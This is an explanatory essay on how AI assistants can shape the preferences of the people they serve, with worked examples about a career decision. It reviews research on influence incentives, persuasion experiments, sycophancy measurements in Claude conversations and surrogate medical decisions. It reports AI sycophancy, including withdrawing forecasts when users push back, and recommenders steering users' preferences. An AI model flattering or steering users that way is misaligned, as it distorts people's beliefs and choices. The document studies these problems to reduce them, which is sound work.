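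They conclude that there may be no objective that suits every case, and that designers have to choose between doing too little and judging which influence is acceptable. Their examples are very small, and in them the designer already knows the person's possible preferences and how they change. The examples are therefore weak evidence about how often the failures occur, but they show that better information about the person wouldn't remove the conflict. In their December 2025 tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Gordon and colleagues were still using the model to ask which preferences a system should serve.

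### How far ahead the system plans

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. Researchers have disagreed about whether a short or long horizon is safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A system with a longer planning horizon can influence people in more ways. If it takes five conversations to change someone's mind, a system that learns to plan only three ahead can't discover how to do it. Shortening the horizon removes such strategies, but also useful ones, such as teaching a difficult idea.

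Second, a longer horizon can make influence more worthwhile. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives a reward of −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one. If doing nothing scores 0, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will influence him. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, influence is the best policy under real-time reward for any sufficiently long horizon.

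Third, a longer horizon can help a system account for the harms of influencing users. Clickbait makes users trust the recommendations less, but a system that plans one step ahead will always choose it because it gets more clicks today. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

The second effect could decide Ana's career. Suppose her values change after one year and each option keeps the same scores every year. Under real-time reward, the family-centred Ana judges the first year and the new Ana judges the rest. Over *N* years, this is Pettigrew's average with *a* equal to 1/*N*. Staying has the highest total for horizons of one or two years, and retraining for three to seven. Moving ties with retraining at eight years and has the highest total from nine years onwards. A designer who set a ten-year horizon for technical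 reasons would give Ana's present self a tenth of the weight, probably without realising it.

In this example, the assistant scores higher by recommending a life that will change her. A system has an influence incentive when its objective makes changing the person part of the best way to score well. Experiments can show whether trained systems act on such incentives, but the calculation shows that an assistant can have one without wanting to manipulate anyone.

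### Idealised preferences

Perhaps the assistant should serve an Ana who knew more and had thought harder, rather than the present Ana or a future one. The best-known proposal like this is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Roughly, a system would aim at what people would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and had become more like the people they hope to be. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. It works well for ordinary mistakes. If Ana prefers moving only because she wrongly thinks she will be home by six, a better-informed Ana would change her mind, and she would probably thank the assistant for telling her.

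Asking what a person would want if they were fully informed and rational helps less when their values change. A family-centred Ana and an income-centred Ana could both know every fact about the three careers, reason perfectly and still disagree. If Paul is right, fully informing Ana would also require her to experience each career, which would change her. Her resulting preference might depend on which career she tried last. Carroll and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward, so it shares the weaknesses of that approach. They add that the person may never be able to reach the ideal cognitive state.

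Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed building the idealised preferences from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. His synthesis combines these into one utility function and adjusts their weights using the person's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about which preferences to have or act on. It also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy and respected, the synthesis drops the date but keeps happiness and respect as goals.

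Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone knows how to extend such fragments to every possible situation, or could check the result, since there are no complete "true" preferences to compare it with. Meta-preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants her values to be simple but doesn't want to lose any of them. People may reject the result, and Armstrong has suggested that if the synthesis were safe enough, a system might subtly steer them towards it, but the meta-preferences were supposed to prevent such steering. Finally, the synthesis describes someone at a particular moment, so an assistant that carried it out for Ana today and again in five years could have two utility functions to choose between.

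Meta-preferences are still useful on their own. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness and thinks jokes are a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would gradually bring about this change. His present preferences count against the change, but his meta-preference supports it. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this meta-preference directly, because its reward functions don't score changes in preferences.

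Ana may feel the same way about one of her possible futures. Suppose she would be happy to become someone who cares more about her work, but is appalled by the thought of putting money first. Because Pettigrew's weights can differ between outcomes, the assistant could give her present self a weight of 0.3 when it evaluates retraining and 0.9 when it evaluates moving. Retraining is then worth 0.69, staying 0.68 and moving 0.47. The exact weights are arbitrary and a lead of 0.01 means little, but Ana can explain why she treats the two futures differently, and the assistant can record her reason. However, the interest-centred Ana would also have meta-preferences, and might not want to change back.

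### Binding a later self

Ana could also try to settle the conflict before moving by telling the assistant to refuse any later request to help her take on weekend work. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food.

What the assistant should do depends partly on why Alice changed her instructions. If she is tempted tonight but will want to eat well again tomorrow, refusing serves a preference she still has. If her health has recovered, the reason for the original instruction no longer applies. If she has decided after months of thought that she would rather enjoy her food than live as long as possible, refusing means enforcing the wishes of her earlier self, whose values were somewhat different.

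Burri discusses a harder case from the published version of Pettigrew's book. Fernando can make a binding choice now to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities when he retires. He wants to do this but knows that, once retired, he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, roughly because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend her pension money on portraits but will prefer to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, which seems wrong. We may approve of Fernando's commitment more because we approve of charity than because present selves have any authority over later ones.

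Parfit's view of personal identity weakens such commitments further. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that the connections between a person at different times are a matter of degree, and that a past commitment binds less as those connections weaken. Ana would most want a commitment to hold if moving changed her a great deal, but on his view it would then have the least authority over her.

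Commitments can also entrench bad changes in preferences. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he might tell the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later asks it to stop. To the system, his instruction looks just like Alice's. An assistant that enforces every advance instruction therefore gives great power to whatever influenced the person just before they gave the instruction.

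For most career decisions, a commitment to delay or reconsider is safer than a commitment to refuse. Ana could write down now why evenings with her family matter to her, and ask the assistant to show her the note before she accepts weekend work. She could also ask it to wait two weeks before sending her acceptance. This would protect her from a passing temptation, and if her preferences had really changed, she would lose only two weeks. She could also ask her present employer for a year's unpaid leave to try the new job, with the option to return. If she wants a stricter rule, she should set an end date and name someone who can release her from it, such as her sister. A living will can't rely on the same safeguards, because the patient may later be unable to reconsider or explain what has changed.

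## Keeping the assistant from steering the person

A two-week delay protects Ana from a passing temptation, but it protects her much less from the influence of an assistant that has spent months asking her questions, choosing which facts to show her and drafting her letters. If the assistant has changed what she wants, that change will probably last longer than two weeks. The assistant therefore needs limits on its influence, and someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

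### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose Ana wants to stay in her job, but after talking to the assistant she wants to retrain. The assistant may have informed her, by telling her that the course offers evening classes. It may have persuaded her, by arguing for retraining with reasons she could examine and reject. Or it may have manipulated her, by mentioning only the pass rate because she tends to say yes when she hears it, or by falsely claiming that the course was almost full.

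*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, which happens to everyone all the time, from permissible preference change and manipulation. It doesn't define the three formally, but it collects criteria from other writers. According to Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to influences that work without the person's awareness, because she then can't understand why she has the preference. This rules out subliminal cues but not learning. The economist Richard Thaler also considers whose interests the influence serves. He uses the word "sludge" for obstacles that keep people from doing what is good for them, such as a recruitment firm's assistant making Ana fill in a long form before it shows her any courses.

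Franklin and colleagues also introduce *preference-change preferences*, which are about how one's preferences form. These differ from meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have. Ana might be glad to become more interested in her work but object if an assistant caused this by flattering her. An acceptable influence has to be consistent with both kinds of preference.

The criteria settle the clear cases but leave many others unresolved. If the assistant describes Ana's children waiting for her at dinner, it appeals to her emotions, but it may also remind her of something she cares about. A useful check is whether the method would still work if the assistant explained it. The assistant could tell Ana that it mentioned the evening classes because she said evenings matter to her, and the information would still help her decide. But if it told her that it was leaving out the dropout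 rate to keep her from hesitating, the explanation itself would probably make her hesitate.

### How training can reward influence

An assistant can learn to influence people without anyone intending it to. The process has four steps.

1. The system gives different replies to similar requests, some frank and some flattering.
2. People rate the replies, or the developer measures how much they use the system.
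3. Training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more common.
4. The score doesn't record why a reply did well. Ana may have approved of it because it helped her, because it flattered her, or because earlier replies had changed what she wanted.

Training an assistant to give replies that people like can make it flatter them most of the time, even if they like flattery only slightly more than frank advice. Suppose an assistant at first gives frank advice 80% of the time and flattering advice 20% of the time, and people approve of 70% of the frank replies and 80% of the flattering ones. Each round of training multiplies each style's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Flattery rises to 22% of replies after one round, 49% after ten and 78% after twenty. These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated.

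Timing makes the problem worse. Ana rates the advice within minutes, but if it was bad, she may not find out until she has missed a year of dinners with her family.

Measuring success by engagement can also lead a system to steer people, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A video site may have far more material for football fans than for birdwatchers, so it can keep people watching longer if it turns them into football fans. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users. At each step, a recommender offered a list of items and the user chose one. The user's preferences then shifted in response to what they had seen.

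A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement pushed a whole group of users towards the same preferences. One that optimised only for the next choice did this too, but less strongly. The researchers used random recommendations to estimate what would have happened without either system. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the next-choice one.

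The simulation shows that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it, but it doesn't measure how strongly real recommenders change people. The researchers took their rules for how preferences shift from an earlier theoretical model, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Two years later, Carroll's formal model of changing preferences showed that judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it can itself favour unwanted influence.

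Evidence from real platforms is less direct. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the mix of posts in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These experiments show that a platform can affect its users, but not that its algorithm had learned to change them because it was rewarded for doing so.

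### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems instructed to persuade people are very good at it, though a system that learned to influence people as a side effect of training may not be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

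| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had several advantages. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

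The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with a debater's 54. The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89), better than the number of *accurate* claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt lied to had almost no correlation with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

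In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence. An AI system increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

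Ana's case differs in important ways. The researchers had told the AI to persuade people about policies that many of them may not have thought about much. Ana has thought a great deal about her family, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But she knows little about the new career, and that is where she depends most on the assistant. The fading is also less reassuring for her than for a voter, because even if the influence lasts only a month, she could resign in that time.

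Informing and persuading are also hard to separate in the experiments, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information. An assistant could steer Ana towards retraining by telling her 37 true things in favour of it and only two in favour of staying, even though each statement would inform her.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Claude models graded each conversation's potential to cause each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it,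 and the examples are invented.

| Kind of distortion | An example for Ana | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | The assistant confirms, without evidence, that her manager is plotting against her | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | It rules that a good mother would stay, and she accepts the verdict | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | It writes her resignation letter and she sends it unread | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

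Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. For education and career, the figure was below 1%. That is only weak reassurance for Ana, because the category presumably includes a lot of homework and CV editing.

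In most of these conversations, people asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the assistant's confident answer, without being pushed against their wishes. Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a person more than the evidence warrants, and rarely from outright fabrication.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm rather than harm itself, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she does afterwards. If Ana asks for a finished resignation letter, she may be giving up a decision she ought to make herself, or she may have made it months ago and want help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and compare the assistant to a doctor, who has great power over a patient's choices but may use it well. They also looked for signs of actual harm,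 such as a user saying they regretted sending a message. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had higher approval rates than average. Approval fell below average where people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, partly because regret was one of the signs the graders looked for. It stayed above average where people had come to believe something false,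 presumably because they hadn't found out. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people.

Whether training does this is less clear. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, the reward functions that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out distorting replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large sets. If it favoured distortion, it should have chosen distorting replies more often as the sets grew, but the rate barely changed. The preference model didn't reward distortion as raw approval would, but choosing replies with it didn't remove distortion either. The result applies to one company's preference model and to unusual prompts, and the researchers describe their grader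 as noisy.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't determine why. The assistant may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. People may also have rated fewer ordinary conversations as the models made fewer simple errors.

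Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance measured sycophancy in conversations much closer to Ana's. The researchers started with a million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. About a quarter of these concerned work and careers. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

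Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the difference may be due to subject matter, since users pushed back most often on relationships. But it also suggests that if Ana objects to a discouraging forecast, the assistant may withdraw it because she is unhappy, even if she has given no reason to change it.

In both studies, Anthropic evaluated its own product with its own models as graders, although *Who's in Charge?* lists affiliations outside Anthropic for two of its four authors. A Claude model may miss faults that it shares with the assistant it is grading. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their main grader's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except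 the severe ones. The researchers have published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis, but outsiders can't check the original conversations. The rates are best read as rough estimates for one assistant, and the differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies work at different points, and the evidence for them is uneven.

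| Remedy | In Ana's case | What researchers have tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalise induced shifts | The system loses points for moving her preferences away from where they would have gone without it | Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users |
| Train against sycophancy | The assistant keeps to a sound forecast when she objects | Anthropic compared models' replies, but not people's decisions |
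| Ask for her view first | She records which way she leans before she gets any advice | Indirect evidence only: Hackenburg and colleagues' participants gave their views first, and AI still moved them |
| Show the case for each option | The assistant argues equally for staying, moving and retraining | Hackenburg and colleagues tested one-sided persuasion, which shows the risk but not the remedy |
| Respect meta-preferences | She says which changes in herself she would welcome | Franklin and colleagues argue for it without an experiment |
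| Constructive alignment | The designer limits how far and by what means the system may change her | Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical outline without an experiment |

**Penalising induced shifts.** To calculate the penalty, Carroll and colleagues compare what the chosen items are worth to the person as she has become with what they would have been worth to her if her preferences had changed in a way the designer considers safe:

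*D* = Σ E[*r*(*x*, *u*) − *r*(*x*, *u*safe)]

Here *x* is the item she chooses at each step, *u* is her preferences under the system, *u*safe is her preferences after a safe change, and *r* is the value of the item to someone with given preferences. In the simulation, the recommender trained with the penalty still kept users engaged, and even the short-sighted recommender did 40% worse than it on this measure.

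Suppose the safe course for Ana is to remain family-centred. If the assistant makes her income-centred and she moves, moving is worth 0.76 to her new self and 0.44 to the self she would have been, so *D* is 0.32. For retraining, *D* is 0.74 − 0.58 = 0.16, and for staying it is 0. If the designer subtracts λ × *D* from each score, the results match Pettigrew's average over Ana's selves, with λ in place of the weight on her present self. A small λ therefore favours moving and a large one favours staying. The penalty controls the assistant's influence, but whoever sets λ also decides how much Ana's new preferences count. The penalty also applies to good changes, so a course that really did broaden her interests would lower the system's score too.

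To train Claude to be less sycophantic in conversations about relationships, Anthropic's researchers identified how people push back in them, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They wrote artificial scenarios with these patterns, had the model produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies. They then tested the new models by giving them the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

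An assistant that never gives way would be no better. Training should teach it to defer to the person about their values but not about facts. When Ana says "you're overestimating how much I care about money", she knows more than the assistant does, and it should change its estimate. When she says "I'm sure I'd be home by six" but the evidence points to eight, it should keep its forecast. A single score for how often the assistant backs down would mix these two kinds of disagreement together.

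**Asking for her view first.** If Ana records her leaning before the assistant advises her, she can see later how much it has changed. Recording it probably won't prevent the change, since the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had all rated their agreement just before the AI shifted it. Sharing it with the assistant may also encourage sycophancy, because the assistant then knows what she would like to hear. She could avoid that by writing her view down privately and sharing it only after she has seen the assistant's analysis.

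**Showing the case for each option.** If, as the persuasion experiments suggest, the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, one sentence about an option's disadvantages won't balance ten sentences of praise. The assistant should give each of Ana's options a similar number of points and amount of space, and keep both small enough for her to check. Equal space can also mislead if one option is much worse. The assistant should then say so, make clear that this is its own judgement, and give its reason.

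**Respecting meta-preferences.** The assistant can ask Ana about her meta-preferences, meaning which changes to her preferences she would welcome and which methods of influence she accepts. She might say, "Challenge me if I'm avoiding something, but don't try to make me care more about money." Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. An assistant that can change her preferences could also change her meta-preferences, so it should save her original answer with the date.

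### Governing how preferences develop

Constructive alignment takes the broadest approach. Kanwal and Tran argue that people's preferences exist in layers, from passing wants to lasting values, that they change, and that they form partly through contact with systems like the assistant. A designer who aims only to satisfy preferences therefore can't tell a system that serves people from one that makes them easier to serve. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve people's well-being, subject to five limits:

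- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't set someone's short-term wants against her deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should still approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with an agreed baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

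Each limit has a loophole on its own. The assistant could make Ana more coherent by talking her out of caring about dinner with her family. It could win her later approval by changing her, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories. It could keep all her beliefs accurate and still steer her by choosing which true facts to mention. The limits are more useful together because bounded influence restricts the first two strategies, and could restrict the third if someone measured how much the selection of facts had influenced her.

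Bounded influence is also the easiest of the five to turn into a number. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between a person's expected preferences with the system and with the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

where *B* and δ are limits that the designer sets. Suppose the assistant moves 0.1 of Ana's weight from family time to interesting work. Adding up the changes in her weights gives a distance of 0.2. If the shift lasts for twelve monthly steps, the total is 2.4, so the first limit restricts how long an influence lasts as well as how large it is.

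As written, the second limit doesn't control the speed of change, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to. If δ is 0.2, the assistant may shift Ana's weights by the full 0.1 overnight, but a slightly larger shift spread over ten years breaks the rule. To limit speed, the designer would have to restrict how much Δ grows from one step to the next.

The practical obstacles are larger. Nobody can observe Ana's preferences directly, let alone the preferences she would have had if she had never used the assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. At present, the proposal mainly helps designers by listing the choices they would otherwise make without noticing.

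### No neutral way to ask

A serious objection to every remedy here is that any way of helping Ana influences her, so forbidding influence is impossible and calling some of it "manipulation" only expresses disapproval of where it leads. The assistant has to word its questions somehow, list the options in some order and decide which facts to mention first. The work on framing and constructed preferences shows that any of these choices can change Ana's answer. Kanwal and Tran accept this and describe elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation". Saying nothing doesn't help, because Ana would then rely on a recruiter, a colleague or the first search result.

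The objection is right that an assistant can't avoid having some effect, but designers can still measure and reduce that effect without finding a perfectly neutral wording. Suppose a developer tells some users the course's pass rate and others its dropout rate, and 60% of the first group choose to retrain compared with 40% of the second. The wording then accounts for a gap of 20 percentage points. The developer can give everyone both figures, check whether their order still matters, and keep the version that affects people's choices least. Influences also differ in kind, since Ana can examine a reason the assistant gives her but not a fact it has deliberately left out.

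The assistant can also disclose its influence, but a general warning is unlikely to be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. A specific disclosure would give Ana something to act on. The assistant could say, "In March you preferred to stay. Since then I've given you nine points in favour of retraining and three in favour of staying. Would you like to hear more of the case for staying?" If a recruitment firm pays for the assistant, the assistant should disclose that and say which options earn the firm a commission. It isn't known whether such messages would protect people, but a developer could test this fairly cheaply by showing them to a random subset of users and comparing their decisions with those of other users.

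Kanwal and Tran suggest that the safeguards should increase with the system's influence. A tool that Ana uses once to compare salaries needs few of them, while an assistant that remembers her, talks to her every week and helps write her letters needs most of them. Limits on what the assistant can send or sign in her name also matter more.

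## Deciding for patients who cannot be asked

Every safeguard so far depends on Ana being able to answer questions, correct the assistant and refuse its advice. Suppose her father has a severe stroke. He is unconscious, his doctors doubt he will ever speak again, and they need to know whether to try to restart his heart if it stops. He left no written instructions, so they ask Ana what he would want.

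### Two standards for choosing on someone's behalf

In many countries, Ana is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen rather than as she prefers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what her father would decide in his present circumstances, if he were able to, from the moral claim that following his decision is the right thing to do. Even a perfect prediction of his decision wouldn't establish the moral claim.

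The other standard is best interests, which means choosing what does most for the patient's overall well-being. Doctors and relatives usually turn to it when they don't know what the patient would have wanted. The two standards can conflict. Ana's father may always have said he would rather die than live in a nursing home, while his doctors have seen many such patients settle there happily. The standards also overlap, because what is good for him depends partly on what he cares about. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* treats the patient's preferences as central to both.

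In a living will, or advance directive, a person records which treatments they would accept. Most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises, so a relative has to predict what the patient would accept.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers test how well relatives predict treatment choices by describing hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer. Each person says which treatments they would want, and a relative separately guesses the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses. The relatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them to make decisions or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

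*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later paper, reports a similar average, with a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. It also includes two small studies in which talking seemed to help. In one, relatives became more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

High agreement can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports that, in 200 pairs of patients and relatives, the relatives correctly predicted 96% of the time whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so always guessing "yes" would have been more accurate. The study therefore also reports kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across four scenarios.

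Relatives tend to overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over thought their partners would want with what the partners themselves had said. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were right, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The confident ones were more accurate than the others, so Ana's confidence is some evidence that she is right, but probably weaker evidence than she thinks.

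Some errors come from relatives projecting their own wishes onto the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may also contribute. In a survey cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white women in the US, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The 68% figure measures how well relatives guess those preferences when researchers ask them to, but many may decide on other grounds at a bedside.

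### How stable treatment wishes are

Even if Ana remembers exactly what her father said two years ago, he may have changed his mind since. Two reviews give different impressions of how often this happens. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of them more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

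Much of the gap could arise because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview. Mistaken answers alone would produce a pattern like this. Suppose a patient never changes his mind but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. His answers in two interviews would conflict 18% of the time. Over seven interviews, the most in any of the studies, he would have a 52% chance of appearing to change at least once.

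But slips don't explain why some groups change more than others. Murali and colleagues found that patients who misunderstood their prognosis changed more in three of the four studies that tested this. Single studies linked change to depression, hopelessness and psychological distress. Patients with no clear preference at the start were also more likely to change. Two studies found more change among cancer patients than among others, although a comparison across studies did not confirm this. Age and gender made no detectable difference.

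Auriemma and colleagues found that older people without a serious illness had less consistent preferences than seriously ill patients, and that wishes to receive a treatment were less stable than wishes to refuse one. They also found that people who had planned their care in advance had steadier preferences, but Murali and colleagues found no such effect in the three trials they reviewed on this question. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, a Spanish study, 86% of patients kept the same preferences. Those who changed them were more likely to have developed new illnesses or lost a relative.

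How stable people's answers are also depends on what the question is about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable answers about the importance of comfort, independence and three other goals. Only 61% did so about extending life, which is what the doctors are asking Ana about.

Changes in people's preferences limit how accurate any prediction can be. If 80% of people would give the same answer a year later, a prediction that repeated each person's earlier answer would be right only 80% of the time. Relatives who are right 68% of the time may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than they seem.

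### Predicting from other people's wishes

If relatives often guess wrong, statistics might do better. The idea goes back to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. They used US surveys to derive one rule for all patients: the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. They tested it on some of the scenarios from the earlier studies of relatives. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%. Both figures are high, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out, but the rule matched the relatives without using any information about the individual patient.

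In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would first survey many people about which treatments they would want in a series of imagined situations. They would also record each person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, religion, health, general values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which wishes. For Ana's father, a doctor would enter his characteristics and condition, and the model would return a probability, such as a 75% chance that he would refuse resuscitation.

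### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model instead. Developers would fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on text that the patient wrote or that describes him, such as social media posts, emails and medical notes. Someone would then describe the clinical situation and ask the model what he would choose. Earp and colleagues hope for something like a digital psychological twin, which could infer that he values independence even if he never wrote about ventilators.

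Developers of either kind of predictor have to decide what it should predict. A team building a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they could train it on the instruction in a patient's file, on what the patient would have wanted, or on what patient and doctor would probably have agreed after talking it over. Instructions on file are the easiest to obtain, but a model trained on them learns to predict what hospitals recorded, and a hospital may have recorded an instruction without properly asking the patient.

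### Where the prediction enters the decision

Shalowitz and colleagues described three ways to use a prediction. Ana could treat it as one piece of evidence and make the final decision herself. The hospital could follow it instead of asking her to decide, which would put the system near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. Or her father could have stated in advance whether he wanted a relative or a predictor to decide.

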